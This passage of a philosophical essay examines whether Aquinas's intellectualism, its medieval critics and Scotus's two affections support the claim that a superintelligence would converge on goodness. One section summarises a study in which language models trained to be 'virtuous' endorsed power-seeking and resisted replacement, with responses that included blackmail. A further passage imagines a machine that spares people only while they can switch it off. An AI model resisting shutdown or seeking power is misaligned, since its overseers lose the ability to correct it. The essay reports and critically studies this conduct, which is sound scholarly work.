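Aquinas also says that moral virtue depends on prudence. To choose well, a person must want the right end and find the right means to it, and finding the means takes prudence. He compares a strong inclination to do good that lacks right reason to a blind horse, which falls harder the faster it runs. But if people need prudence to become virtuous and virtue to become prudent, it seems nobody could acquire either. The definition of practical truth raises the same worry, since it measures judgement by right desire, and desire is right when it agrees with reason.

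Aquinas answers that natural reason, through synderesis, sets the ends of the moral virtues, and prudence does not. Moral virtue makes a person tend towards those ends, and through prudence the person works out how to reach them. Reason therefore grasps the end first, desire for the end follows, and reasoning about the means comes last. This removes the logical circle, because the most general ends depend on neither virtue nor prudence.

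The answer also suggests how someone might begin to acquire virtue and prudence. Aquinas thinks some people are naturally inclined towards particular virtues and judge rightly about the ends of those virtues. Nobody has prudence by nature, because the means to an end vary too much from one person and situation to another. People acquire it through teaching and experience, so he expects to find it more in the old than in the young. A child who shares toys because a parent insists has neither virtue nor prudence, but may gradually acquire both.

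However, the answer does not support premise 4, because it explains how people can become prudent but not why more intelligent people would be more likely to do so. The swindler also has synderesis, and has had as much teaching and experience as anyone.

### What is left of premise 4

Aquinas's account of prudence allows that a greater intellect could know general moral truths better, since people can study ethics without being good. But he denies that greater intelligence makes someone a better judge of what to do in a particular situation unless their desires are already right.

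The convergence argument needs the claim he denies. Premise 5, that the will follows the intellect's judgement, is plausible for judgements about the case at hand. The swindler's will follows his judgement about the widow's savings, not his general opinion about stealing. If premise 4 covers only general knowledge, a superintelligence could know every moral truth in general terms and still judge, in a particular case, that it should take our resources. A Thomist could add the premise that the machine's desires are right from the start, but this assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove.

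Costa might reply that it takes no special prudence to judge that extermination is wrong. But the swindler's case isn't hard either, and he still goes wrong because of what he wants.

A more serious reply is that Aquinas's explanation relies on passions, such as greed, which a machine might not have. Without them, it might apply its general knowledge to particular cases without distortion. Aquinas places temperance and courage in the sensory desires, so a being without such desires would not need those virtues. But he places justice in the will itself. He argues that a person's will needs no virtue to want the good suited to that person, but does need one to want a neighbour's good, because that good lies beyond it. An intellect without passions could therefore see its own good clearly and still have no settled concern for ours. Aquinas is discussing human beings, and a different nature might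 be more generous, but he does not suggest that intelligence would make a being more generous.

### Can a machine be prudent?

Recent writers on artificial virtue mostly deny that AI could be prudent, though not always because of desire. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) argue that AI could not have *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for what Aquinas calls prudence. They grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI could learn good habits from a large set of praiseworthy decisions, although it would have no feelings. They compare such an AI to a nice teenager, who wants to do the right thing but can't always tell what it is. A wise adult can tell, and also knows when to break a rule. Groff and Symons think no program could do this, because the only rule that covers every case is to do what a wise person would do.

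In one of Groff and Symons's examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets a chance to hear his favourite band, a lifelong wish. Some people would forgive him for breaking the promise. Groff and Symons expect that a machine could not rank the two considerations. They ask whether further training to teach it when one principle outweighs another would itself need ranking against other training.

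Part of Groff and Symons's evidence is now out of date. They cite Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that learned to follow 19 rules but could not settle conflicts between them. Language models now routinely weigh conflicting considerations and give reasons for the result. Groff and Symons could reply that this is still generalization from examples. But people also learn to judge from examples, so Groff and Symons need a further reason to think that what people acquire this way is different in kind. They rely on Aristotle's view that wisdom is a power that no set of regular responses can capture, but someone who does not share his metaphysics may not accept that view.

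Groff and Symons imagine a machine with decent habits and poor judgement. This is nearly the reverse of the convergence argument, which starts from excellent judgement and expects good desires to follow. They add that a machine with a teenager's moral judgement should not reassure anyone worried about superintelligence. Aquinas's blind horse illustrates that danger well, since a well-meaning machine with great power and no prudence could do more harm than a weak one.

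Tabaczek points out that, for Aquinas, moral virtue involves the passions, which machines seem to lack. This is a reason to doubt that machines could have temperance or courage, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could have justice, since *Treatise on Virtue* notes that some moral virtues could exist without passions. Tabaczek also argues that a prudent agent needs at least an intuitive grasp of human nature and its final end, the vision of God. He allows that a medical system with data about a patient and what the patient needs to flourish might have "machine prudence". In Aquinas's terms, this is probably closer to art. Aquinas says that navigation and medicine require deliberation because their means are uncertain, and that people call a good practitioner prudent only by comparison.

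Several writers separate being virtuous from behaving virtuously. Tabaczek reports that Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp think AI can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, and that Derek Schuurman speaks of "virtue-by-proxy". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) emphasizes that Aristotle evaluates the dispositions behind actions as well as the actions. The distinction matters for testing because the swindler's first payouts look just like those of an honest fund. Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, thinks that research on artificial virtue has focused too narrowly on Aristotelian moral virtue. A broader concept would make it easier to call machines virtuous, but one that covered any excellent disposition would also cover the swindler's skills.

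Even a machine that behaved virtuously might be hard to control. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on answers that the same model or another had rewritten to fit a list of principles. One list described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, who pursues excellence with autonomy and self-respect and has virtues such as honesty and justice. A second described a subordinate agent, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, and a third described helpful and harmless behaviour in general terms.

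The researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 779 statements, such as that they would seek as much power as possible. They also had some models play an assistant that learns from staff emails that its organization plans to replace or restrict it. The virtuous models endorsed the largest number of risky statements, and they resisted such plans more than the subordinate models. But they were better at refusing to help with crimes and harassment, because the subordinate models more often did what users asked.

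Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that they measured autonomy and resistance to control, not the models' ultimate aims. They scored both blackmail and a request for reconsideration as resistance, though a just person might well make such a request. The result also depends on their choice of virtues. Tabaczek includes docility, or readiness to learn from others, under prudence, and humility under temperance. Training that emphasized these virtues might have produced models that accepted correction more easily.

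## Non-consideration and knowing wrongdoing

People sometimes do things they know to be wrong, which seems to contradict premise 5. If the will follows what the intellect judges best, someone who knows better should choose better. A voluntarist can say that the will went against the intellect's judgement, but Aquinas can't, because he thinks the will has a natural inclination "always to follow the judgment of the reason". Hoffmann (2020) points out in *Intellectualist Accounts of the Angelic Fall* that an intellectualist has to find some cognitive deficiency behind every evil act. Aquinas therefore needs to find one even in people who know better.

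### Knowledge held and knowledge in use

Socrates thought all wrongdoing was ignorance. In *Of The Cause Of Sin, On The Part Of The Sensitive Appetite*, a question of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that Socrates was partly right. Nobody pursues something evil unless it seems good to them in some way, so every wrong choice involves some ignorance or error. But experience shows that many people act against what they know.

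Aquinas reconciles these claims by distinguishing ways of knowing. A person can know a general rule and fail to apply it to the case at hand, as the swindler does with the widow's savings. A person can also know something without thinking about it. Someone who has learned geometry can recall a theorem whenever she likes, but she isn't thinking about theorems while she buys bread. Aquinas calls this habitual knowledge, as opposed to actual knowledge, which is in use. Even knowledge that a particular act is wrong can be merely habitual, and Aquinas sees no difficulty in someone acting against knowledge he isn't using.

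Passion is one of the things that keep knowledge out of use. It takes up attention, so that less is left for anything else. It often inclines people towards the opposite of what they know in general. It can also affect the body so strongly that reason no longer works freely, as happens in sleep or drunkenness. Following Aristotle, Aquinas says that a weak-willed person's reasoning contains four propositions, two general and two particular. His example is fornication, and written out in full it runs:

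- No fornication is lawful.
- This would be fornication.
- Pleasure is to be pursued.
- This would be pleasant.

The propositions about fornication imply that the man should refrain, and those about pleasure imply that he should go ahead. Passion keeps him from drawing the first conclusion, so he reasons from the propositions about pleasure instead, and his will follows. He may even say aloud that he ought not to do it, but Aquinas compares him to a drunk who says profound things he is in no state to judge. But passion does not force him. Later in the *Summa* (New Advent translation), Aquinas says that even violent passions are only the occasion of such failures, because a person who still has the use of reason can always resist.

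On this account the man's will follows the judgement he is using. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought the account left something out. According to Jensen (2009), Davidson wanted a further judgement that weighs the pleasure against the rule and reaches an overall verdict. He argued that Aquinas has no room for one, since it would have to include passion's premise, which Aquinas considers false. This matters for premise 5 because, if someone can conclude that, all things considered, he should refrain, and then go ahead anyway, his will has not followed his judgement at all.

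Hoffmann and Michon distinguish the verdict of conscience from the last practical judgement, the one that leads to the choice, and this suggests a reply. A man whose conscience forbids a pleasure can go on thinking about what makes it worthwhile, and may end with a different judgement. The reply protects premise 5 but makes it hard to test. If whatever a person does shows what he judged last, no wrongdoing could count against the premise.

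### Sin from malice

People also do wrong calmly and on purpose. Aquinas calls this sinning from malice, and in *Malice as a Cause of Sin* he traces it to a disorder in the will, which loves a lesser good more than a greater one. He compares the sinner to a patient who, without doing anything wrong, knowingly accepts the loss of a leg because he loves his life more. Similarly, a person who loves money more than justice can knowingly make an unjust deal, though he doesn't want injustice for its own sake. Aquinas's example is a lecher who would like to have his pleasure without offending God, but would rather offend God than go without it.

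Aquinas finds a kind of ignorance even in sins of malice. Some wrongdoers do not know that what they are doing is bad. Others know it in general, but passion keeps them from seeing that the act is bad here and now. The person who sins from malice knows that the act is bad, and is ignorant only in thinking the evil worth accepting for the sake of some good.

So his will follows his judgement about what is best, but that judgement reflects what he already loves. A machine without passions would therefore not necessarily be safe. It could not be weak-willed in Aquinas's sense, but it might still rank goods wrongly. Learning more about the harm it would do need not change that ranking, just as a more detailed description of the amputation doesn't change the patient's mind.

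Aquinas considers malice more serious than weakness. Someone who sins from weakness soon repents once the passion fades, whereas someone who sins from malice is wrong about the end he is pursuing. Aquinas repeats Aristotle's comparison of weakness to an intermittent illness and malice to a chronic one.

Malice can arise without a long habit of wrongdoing. Someone who refrained from a sin only because he feared hell or hoped for heaven sins without resistance once he loses that fear or hope. An equivalent machine would spare people only because they could switch it off. Until they lost that power, its behaviour would look like that of a machine that cared about them.

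Malice always presupposes some disorder in the person, so it cannot explain how a well-ordered will first goes wrong. Aquinas agrees that any chain of sins causing other sins must begin with a sin that no earlier sin caused.

### The carpenter and the ruler

In the first of his questions *On Evil*, Aquinas takes up this problem by asking whether good can cause evil. Nobody aims at evil as such, he argues, so it comes about as a side effect, just as a man digging a grave may find treasure. An adulterer, for example, wants pleasure, but the pleasure does not compel him the way fire heats water. He can refuse it however attractive it is, so the source of the wrong is his will.

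Aquinas also thinks that a voluntary wrong comes from a deficiency in the will that must exist before the wrong choice. This deficiency is hard to identify. In *Of God and His Creatures* he rules out a lack of power, because weakness calls for compassion, not punishment. If the deficiency were itself a fault, an earlier fault would have to explain it. If it were not a fault, it is unclear how it could lead to one. Aquinas considers the objection that a stone's inability to see does no harm, because stones are not supposed to see.

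Aquinas answers with the example of a carpenter who should use a ruler to cut wood straight. If the carpenter cuts without it and the cut is crooked, the cause is his failure to use the ruler. Aquinas thinks people should likewise measure their pleasures, and everything else in their lives, by the rule of reason and God's law.

Not using a rule is not a fault in itself. The carpenter does not have to hold his ruler all day, and nobody can or must think about moral rules all the time. Aquinas borrows Augustine's comparison of this absence to silence or darkness. The carpenter goes wrong only when he starts to cut without the ruler, and a person is at fault only when he goes on to choose without considering the rule.

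Suppose an official awards building contracts. On Sunday he works in his garden and does not think about the rule against bribes, and this is no fault. On Monday a contractor offers him a holiday, and he thinks about the beach and accepts. On Aquinas's account, his fault lies in accepting without having considered the rule. Aquinas says we need not look for a cause of his failure to consider it, because the will's freedom to act or not to act (its freedom of exercise) is enough to explain it.

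### The regress objection

The French Thomist Jacques Maritain called this "one of the most original of his philosophical discoveries". But intellectualists in particular have trouble saying whether the official willed not to consider the rule. If he did, his will followed some judgement, perhaps that he need not bother with the rule just then. That judgement was mistaken, so he must have failed to consider something when he made it, and this earlier failure needs the same kind of explanation, and so on without end. If he did not will the omission, it merely happened to him, and it is hard to see why he is to blame.

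Aquinas replies that failing to consider the rule is an absence, not an act, so it needs no further cause. This ends the regress but does not explain much, because the official's freedom would have explained his considering the rule just as well.

Barnwell, in *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery*, argues that the account fails for another reason. The omission must be voluntary, or the official could not be blamed for what it leads to, but it must also be blameless, or the regress begins again. Barnwell uses W. Matthews Grant's distinction between two possible meanings of "not considering the rule" and argues that neither makes sense of Aquinas's account.

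It could mean that the rule was not in the official's mind at all. Barnwell argues that nobody can then expect him to have recalled it unless something prompted him. If the prompt was that he recognised the holiday as a bribe, he was already thinking of the rule, because to see something as a bribe is to see that one should refuse it. If instead he has a duty to ask of everything he does whether it is wrong, he should have considered the rule on Monday whatever he was thinking about on Sunday, so his innocent inattention beforehand explains nothing.

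It could also mean that he had the rule in mind but chose on other grounds. Barnwell replies that Aquinas would then be contradicting himself, because he would be saying that the fault lies in choosing without choosing by the rule, but not in failing to choose by the rule.

Barnwell may be too quick about the case in which the agent does not have the rule in mind. A carpenter knows that a piece of wood needs measuring before he knows how long it is. Similarly, the official might know that he should check any gift from a contractor before he recalls what the rule says about holidays. That knowledge could prompt him to consider the rule without already giving him the answer. This reply works better for cases that take some thought than for flagrant ones like extermination, where seeing what the act is comes very close to seeing that it is wrong. It also doesn't explain why the official failed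 to check if he knew that he should.

### Attempts to stop the regress

The philosopher Scott MacDonald looks for the answer within the intellect. As Hoffmann and Michon describe his reading, people control their choices because they can judge their own judgements. The official can ask himself whether he is right to think the holiday harmless, and if he decides he is wrong, he will choose differently. But then something has to settle this second judgement. Hoffmann and Michon report that MacDonald mentions this problem and offers no solution.

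David Gallagher holds that the will controls the knowledge behind a free choice. He stops the regress by letting the will help determine which judgement becomes final, without any earlier judgement fully settling what the will does. But premise 5 then fails, because at that point the will is not simply following the intellect.

Eleonore Stump thinks Aquinas holds that a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided. She relies on passages in which Aquinas says that some sins happen too suddenly for free choice to prevent them. If she is right, the official could be to blame for his omission even if he could not have avoided it, and his blame would not have to depend on an earlier choice.

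Hoffmann and Michon object that Aquinas says a voluntary sin requires the ability to avoid each individual sin. They take him to mean that everyone slips eventually, but nobody has to slip on any particular occasion. Nobody can stay attentive indefinitely, because the mind needs rest and has other things to do. When a passion comes on too suddenly for thought, they trace the blame to an earlier time, when the person could have prepared for it. That only moves the question to the earlier time, since one can also ask why the person failed to prepare.

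Their own answer is that the official's reasons explain why he accepted the holiday, but are not reasons for accepting it rather than refusing it. They contrast practical reasoning with technical reasoning, which works within a fixed set of ends. If a doctor's only aim is to save her patient, the medical facts may settle which treatment she gives. But an army doctor may also give up on a patient because others need her more, and medicine cannot settle whether she should. The drawback is that if two officials have the same reasons and only one takes the holiday, the difference between them looks like luck.

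The paperclip maximizer has a single final goal, so it resembles the doctor who thinks only about medicine, and its reasons would determine what it did. A machine with a will like ours could always consider other ends, so it could turn away from a bad goal, but also from a good one.

Much of this dispute is about blame, which matters less for safety. If Barnwell is right, Aquinas has not explained how the official can be guilty, but the contractor still gets the contract. Similarly, a machine that harmed people through a lapse of attention would be just as dangerous whether or not it was to blame.

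### Whether a greater intellect would escape

Aquinas's account depends partly on human limits. People cannot always attend to the rules they know, but a superintelligence might be able to check everything it did against every moral rule it knew, without getting tired or being distracted by passions. If people slip because their attention gives out, a superintelligence would lack one of our main reasons for slipping, which gives the convergence argument some support.

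But an agent that can attend to a rule may not do so. A carpenter with a ruler in his hand may still cut by eye because he is in a hurry or trusts his skill. A superintelligence would have to pick out the small part of its large store of knowledge that mattered for each decision, and it might judge that checking a rule was not worth the time. Aquinas gives a similar account of the fallen angels, who had no passions to distract them.

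Engineers could try to remove the problem by preventing the machine from acting until it had compared the action with a list of rules. The machine would then behave only as well as the list, just as a saw that runs along a guide cuts only as straight as the guide. Its good behaviour, like good behaviour that comes from training, would not show that greater understanding makes a mind safe. If the check only reminded the machine of the rules, it would do nothing about malice, since the person who sins from malice already knows that the act is wrong.

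Aquinas thinks that every created will can fail in this way, because it is subject to a rule other than itself. God is his own rule and therefore cannot err, just as a carpenter whose hand was the ruler could not make a crooked cut. A superintelligence would be a creature, so however intelligent it became, it would still have to consult a rule other than itself.

### Why those who see God cannot sin

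The blessed in heaven are creatures too, but Aquinas thinks they can no longer sin, because anyone who sees God cannot help loving him. The official could forget the rule against bribes because the beach was more pleasant to think about. Those who see God have nothing better to turn to, and since Aquinas thinks their vision is unbroken, they never stop considering what they know of God.

The blessed angels still have free choice. Hoffmann and Michon suggest that these angels can choose which other angels to talk to and what to talk about, and can decide how to help the people in their care. But all of their options are good.

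Knowing about God does not have the same effect. A theologian may be able to prove that happiness lies in God, but he can stop thinking about the proof, as the woman buying bread stops thinking about geometry. A machine that knew far more theology than he did could also stop thinking about it.

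## The Paris condemnation of 1277 and the dispute over the will

Aquinas traced every wrong choice to some ignorance, error or failure to consider. On 7 March 1277, three years to the day after his death, the Bishop of Paris forbade the teaching of several claims that sound much like his. Theologians argued for decades about what the ban meant. Much of the argument was about whether a person can judge rightly and still choose wrongly, and premise 5 depends on the same question.

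### What Tempier condemned

The bishop, Stephen Tempier, published a list of 219 theses that scholars in the arts faculty of the University of Paris had been discussing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, anyone who taught or listened to them faced excommunication unless they reported to the bishop or the university's chancellor within seven days. Most of the theses concern matters unrelated to the will, such as the eternity of the world, the nature of angels and the Eucharist.

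Pope John XXI had asked Tempier in January to look into rumours of heresy, but the list may not have been a response. Tempier does not mention the request, and the pope wrote to him again in late April, apparently unaware that Tempier had condemned anything. Sixteen masters of theology advised Tempier. According to Porro's *Filosofia e scienza teologica in Enrico di Gand*, Henry of Ghent is the only one historians can name for certain.

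Williams, in *John Duns Scotus*, counts sixteen propositions about the will and its freedom. Several come close to premise 5. The Latin text, *Opiniones ducentae undeviginti Sigeri de Brabantia, Boetii de Dacia aliorumque*, includes these:

- If reason is right, the will is right too.
- The will necessarily pursues what reason firmly believes, and cannot hold back from what reason dictates.
- Once a person has reached a conclusion about what to do, the will is no longer free.
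- While passion lasts and knowledge of the particular case is in use, the will cannot act against it.

Tempier rarely explained what was wrong with a thesis, but he did for the claim about right reason. He thought it contradicted Augustine and implied that people need only knowledge, not God's grace, to have a right will. This was the error of Pelagius, a fifth-century monk who taught that people could live rightly by their natural powers. Tempier was therefore rejecting the idea that knowing enough makes a person good, and the convergence argument relies on a version of that idea.

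Tempier qualified his condemnation of another article, which holds that the soul wills nothing unless something else moves it. He called this an error if it means that the desired object fully explains the will's movement, so the object could still be part of the explanation. The list therefore excludes strict intellectualism but does not require anyone to accept Henry's own theory.

### Whether Aquinas was a target

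Tempier named nobody, but the title of the Latin text attributes the opinions to Siger of Brabant and Boethius of Dacia, two masters of arts, and historians have usually treated them as the main targets. When Roland Hissette searched their known works and three anonymous writings from the arts faculty, he could trace only 79 of the theses to these texts with any probability. Another 72 were uncertain, and he could not find the remaining 68 at all. Tempier accused the arts scholars of spreading errors, not of inventing them, so he may have taken some of the theses from Greek or Arabic philosophers, students' debates or theologians.

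John Wippel argues that some of the condemned articles came from Aquinas, and Hissette disagrees. The articles on the will are especially hard to assign, partly because the arts masters had been reading Aquinas and partly because scholars read Aquinas differently. In Bowlin's example, a traveller necessarily chooses the ship he judges best, and Bowlin compares this necessity with the article that says the will cannot hold back from what reason dictates. If Hoffmann and Michon are right that Aquinas rejected any such determinism, he would have agreed with Tempier in rejecting that article.

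In *Peter of John Olivi's Case against Aquinas's Explanation of the Causes*, Whitehouse (2022) suspects that Aquinas partly concealed his views. A condemnation in December 1270 had already included the theses that the will chooses by necessity and that free choice is a passive power. This could explain why Aquinas attacked necessity so fiercely in *On Evil*, but he may simply have meant what he wrote.

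Tempier may also have opened a separate inquiry into Aquinas later that month, though historians dispute the evidence. According to Kent's *Evil in Later Medieval Philosophy* (2007), the alleged inquiry concerned Aquinas's view that a human being has only one substantial form, not his account of the will.

### The case against a will bound to judgement

Hoffmann (2020), in *Voluntarism and the Condemnation of Intellectualism*, reports Henry of Ghent's view that the intellect does not control its own acts. Someone who understands a sound proof, for example, can't decide to find it invalid. If the will had to follow the intellect, nothing in a person would control what the person did. Henry concludes that all control lies in the will, so the will must be able to move itself and to choose against the intellect's judgement of what is best.

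The last step is the doubtful one, because even if all control lies in the will, a person might use it earlier, by deciding what to think about, and then follow whatever judgement results. Giles of Rome, a theologian who had probably studied under Aquinas, came to hold a similar view. Kent, drawing on work by Peter Eardley, describes Giles's example of fornication, which can seem good or bad depending on whether a person attends to its pleasure or its disorder. Giles thought the will determines how it seems by focusing on one aspect, and he compared the will to a king advised by the intellect.

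The Franciscans similarly objected that if a person can will either of two things only because the intellect can see good in both, then the will's freedom comes from the intellect and is not its own. Soon after the condemnation, the Franciscan William de la Mare compiled corrections to Aquinas's writings. According to Kent, theologians in the following years often cited the condemned articles against Aquinas's views on the will.

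Peter Olivi, another Franciscan, disapproved of how the authorities had conducted the condemnation but thought the theses were dangerous. Within a year he wrote a long question on free choice, which Whitehouse analyses. Olivi thought that Aquinas, by explaining wrongdoing through a loss of knowledge, had moved the blame from the wrong act to whatever caused the loss. On that account, a man who no longer sees that his act is wrong can be blamed only for having let himself lose that knowledge.

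Olivi applied this to the sins of Adam and the rebel angels. If an error caused their first sin, that error came before it and so was not itself a sin. Their fault would then be slight, and God's punishment, which fell on the angels for ever and on all of Adam's descendants, would be unjust. He also imagined a master of theology who knows everything about divine law and the virtues, and who steals, fornicates or kills. Olivi asked whether it was impossible for this man to understand, while sinning, that his act was against the law of God, and whether Aristotle had ever proved that a bad habit must blind him.

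Aquinas can partly answer both points. He locates the carpenter's fault in the act itself, cutting without the ruler, and he could say that the learned master sins from malice. But Olivi's disagreement goes deeper than ignorance, since he denies that what a person thinks best, even all things considered, determines what the person does.

Olivi cites the way people explain their choices as evidence. They may say that they chose something because it seemed best, but he notes that a thing can be better in one respect and worse in another, and that often nothing seems best. Or they may say that it pleased them, which he takes to mean that their own will was the only cause. If a passion had settled the matter, he argues, they would say that it had driven or seduced them. He adds that a God who needed a determining reason for every choice could not have chosen between this world and another equally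 good.

### Godfrey's reply

Godfrey of Fontaines, who taught theology at Paris and protested against the condemnation, thought that such a will made no sense. De Wulf reports that Godfrey devoted almost the whole of his sixth *Quodlibet*, a record of public debates, to attacking Henry's theory. Godfrey denied that the will moves itself at all, even in choosing the means to an end. He held that the sole cause of an act of will is the desired object as the person knows it.

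He relied on the principle that nothing can take itself from being able to do something to actually doing it. Suppose a woman could accept either of two posts. If her will is equally open to both, nothing in it could produce one choice rather than the other. Saying that her will moved itself to accept the first post only repeats that she accepted it. In Bowlin's more general statement of the intellectualist point, a will that moved itself independently of any judgement about the good would be acting "quite literally, without reason", and nobody, including the woman, could understand what it did.

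Henry had a partial answer. He too held that the will needs an object from the intellect, so the woman always has some reason for what she chooses. She may still lack a reason for choosing it over the alternative, but people accept this whenever they choose between equally good things. Choosing the post she judges worse is more troubling, because she has a reason to do the opposite. Henry would say that wrongdoing is exactly this kind of choice.

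Godfrey had to explain how anyone could be free or blameworthy if the object causes the choice. *Non quaecumque necessitas* (2017) reports that he understood freedom less as a capacity to choose than as the ability of each power to do its proper work well. On this account the will is free when it conforms to reason's judgement, because reason is the power that can assess the good. On blame, *Godfrey of Fontaines on the Moral Imputability* reports that he held people have power over the inner acts of thinking and wanting from which their outward acts come. But in his theory people control their choices only by deliberating, and *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* finds that he never explains how they control their deliberation. The same regress troubles Aquinas's account of the official and the bribe.

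### The masters' proposition

Later in March 1277 Bishop Tempier charged Giles with 51 errors taken from one of Giles's books. Giles refused to recant and left the university. In June 1285 Pope Honorius IV ordered the Paris theologians to reconsider the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giles of Rome* says that he recanted only part of what Tempier's inquiry had censured, and he was a master of theology by 1287.

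An assembly of these theologians also accepted a thesis that Giles had taught, which became known as the *propositio magistralis*, or masters' proposition. Kent gives two surviving versions. One reads "there is no evil in the will unless there is error in reason", and the other adds "or at least some lack of knowledge".

Historians disagree about when the masters accepted the proposition. Robert Wielockx thinks that they accepted it in March 1277 and reaffirmed it in 1285, while Ludwig Hödl thinks that they first accepted it in 1285. Hödl points out that no surviving text mentions it before 1285 or 1286, and that the only clear evidence for the earlier date comes from John of Pouilly, who wrote about thirty years after the events. Hödl seems to have the better case, since Aquinas's defenders would have had strong reason to cite the proposition before 1285 if the masters had already accepted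 it. Either way, the theology faculty officially challenged the condemned articles within eight years of the condemnation.

The masters' proposition conflicts with Tempier's list. If there is no badness in the will without error in reason, then whenever reason is free of error, the will is free of badness. This is very nearly the thesis that if reason is right, the will is right too, which Tempier had forbidden anyone at Paris to teach. Some theologians concluded that the condemnation had to be interpreted in light of the proposition.

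Henry of Ghent could not easily give up either the condemnation or the proposition, because he had advised Tempier and had attended the meeting that accepted the proposition. He argued in 1286 that they were compatible. Under the proposition, a bad will never occurs without error or ignorance, but the error or ignorance need not cause the bad will. Henry thought that the will goes wrong by itself and that its movement produces the error in the intellect.

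If the condemned thesis concerns a single moment, this reading does not remove the contradiction, since at any moment when reason is wholly right the will would still be right. Henry needs the thesis to mean that right reason produces a right will, or guarantees one in advance. That meaning fits Tempier's stated objection, since he was worried that knowledge would take the place of grace. But the articles could be read very differently. Hoffmann (2023), in *John of Pouilly's Intellectualist Reading of the March 7, 1277 Condemnation*, shows that John, a strong intellectualist, took several of the articles on intellect and will as support for his own side, against Henry's interpretation.

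### Whether the error comes first

The masters' proposition is the closest medieval counterpart to premise 5, though it claims less. Premise 5 implies the proposition, because if the will always follows the intellect's judgement of what is best, a bad choice must come from a bad judgement. The reverse does not hold, because someone might judge one of two innocent pleasures better and choose the other, which would contradict premise 5 without any badness in the will.

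The proposition's support for the convergence argument depends on when the error occurs. On an intellectualist reading, the official who is offered a holiday by a contractor first loses sight of the rule against bribes, or misjudges it, and then accepts. On Henry's reading, he can see clearly that he should refuse until his will turns towards the holiday, and that turn makes the holiday look harmless to him.

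Suppose engineers could inspect every belief of a machine with such a will. If a bad choice requires a prior error, they could find and correct the error before the machine chose badly, and a machine that never erred about the good would never turn bad. If Henry is right, they might find no error until the machine had already turned bad. Its record of sound judgement would not guarantee that it would stay good, because its judgement would stay sound only as long as its will stayed good.

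The longer wording weakens the argument further, even if the defect in reason comes first. Lack of knowledge is more common than error, since every finite mind lacks some knowledge. If failing to think of a rule also counts, a machine could have a bad will without any false beliefs. The convergence argument therefore needs the shorter wording, the intellectualist reading, and premise 4, which makes the error unlikely.

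### What a condemnation can show

Tempier's decree shows that he and some of his advisers thought intellectualism endangered the faith, but not that intellectualism is false. He was judging the theses against revealed truth, and his one explicit argument about reason and the will assumes that nobody can have a right will without grace. Someone who rejects that doctrine has no reason to accept his conclusion. Even someone who accepts it could reply that grace works partly by correcting a person's reason.

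The decree also did not settle the matter for Catholics. It was the act of a local bishop, and on 14 February 1325, two years after the pope had made Aquinas a saint, a later Bishop of Paris, Stephen Bourret, revoked it so far as it touched Aquinas's teaching. Maier's *Der Widerruf der «Articuli Parisienses» (1277) im Jahr 1325* studies the revocation. Bourret's act is no better as evidence that Aquinas was right, because he neither approved nor rejected the articles but left them open to free discussion. The masters' vote for their proposition carries more weight because they were experts on the question, but Henry and Godfrey could each accept the proposition in his own sense.

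The episode counts against Costa's view that voluntarism began with the decline of scholasticism. Olivi and Henry were writing within about a dozen years of Aquinas's death, when scholasticism was flourishing, and they had read him closely.

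## Scotus on the affections for advantage and for justice

If a will can go against the intellect's judgement of what is best, as Henry of Ghent and Peter Olivi held, something besides that judgement has to incline it. John Duns Scotus (c. 1265–1308), a Scottish Franciscan who began lecturing on theology at Oxford some twenty years after the Paris condemnation, gave the fullest medieval account of what else inclines the will. He held that a will has an affection for advantage, which inclines it towards its own perfection, and an affection for justice, which inclines it towards what is good in its own right. On this account premise 5 is false, because a mind could judge correctly that it ought to spare someone and still choose its own advantage.

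### Anselm's half-built angel

Scotus took the two affections from Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109). In his dialogue *De casu diaboli* (*The Fall of the Devil*), Anselm tries to explain how an angel God made good could turn bad. Haratine's *How Anselm Separates Morality from Happiness* goes through the passage in which a teacher asks his student to imagine God assembling an angel in stages.

At first the angel has the power to will but no inclination towards anything. Anselm argues that it could never begin to will, because to move itself to will it would already have to be willing something. God then gives it a will for happiness and nothing else. The angel can now choose and can turn down good things, much as a person in Haratine's example refuses a bagel after a meal because she would be happier without it. But it does everything for the sake of happiness, and Anselm thinks it is no more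 just or unjust than a horse eating grass.

Next the teacher supposes that God gives the angel only a will for justice. Anselm denies that this angel is just either, since it cannot will anything else. The angel needs both wills to be just or unjust. The will for justice then tempers the will for happiness, but the angel can still choose happiness over justice.

Anselm is concerned here with praise and blame. His angel with only a will for justice does right every time but deserves no credit for it, and someone worried about dangerous machines would be glad to have it. The convergence argument implies that any sufficiently able mind would be about as reliable as that angel. Anselm thinks a mind would need a gift from its maker to be that reliable. He calls the will for happiness natural but holds that justice is separable, so angels and human beings can lose it and still know by reason what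 is right. If knowing what is right includes judging it best, this contradicts premise 5.

### Scotus's version of the angel

Scotus treats the two affections at length in the *Ordinatio*, the version of his Oxford lectures that he kept revising until he died, where he too explains how the angels fell. *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition* (Schumacher 2024) quotes the central passage, in which Scotus supposes that an angel has an intellect and the affection for advantage but lacks the affection for justice. This angel would have a "merely intellective appetite", which would tend as strongly as possible towards the best thing its intellect presented, as eyesight tends towards the best thing to see.

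This angel could understand mathematics, the natures of things and what other beings need to live well. It would also want its own happiness with all its strength, and would be unable to restrain that desire. Scotus does not think it would be sinning, because it could not do otherwise.

The affection for justice enables a will, such as the angel's, to decline to follow its natural inclination or to follow it less intensely. Scotus sees nothing wrong with wanting happiness, but he thinks a free being has to moderate the desire, and can fail by wanting happiness too intensely, too soon or without having earned it. Williams reports that, for Scotus, the angels who fell first loved themselves too much, then wanted happiness for themselves inordinately, and only then rejected God. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2*, a summary of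 the philosopher John Hare's work, Lucifer started from the love of union with God, which is good in itself, and came to love it too much as his own advantage.

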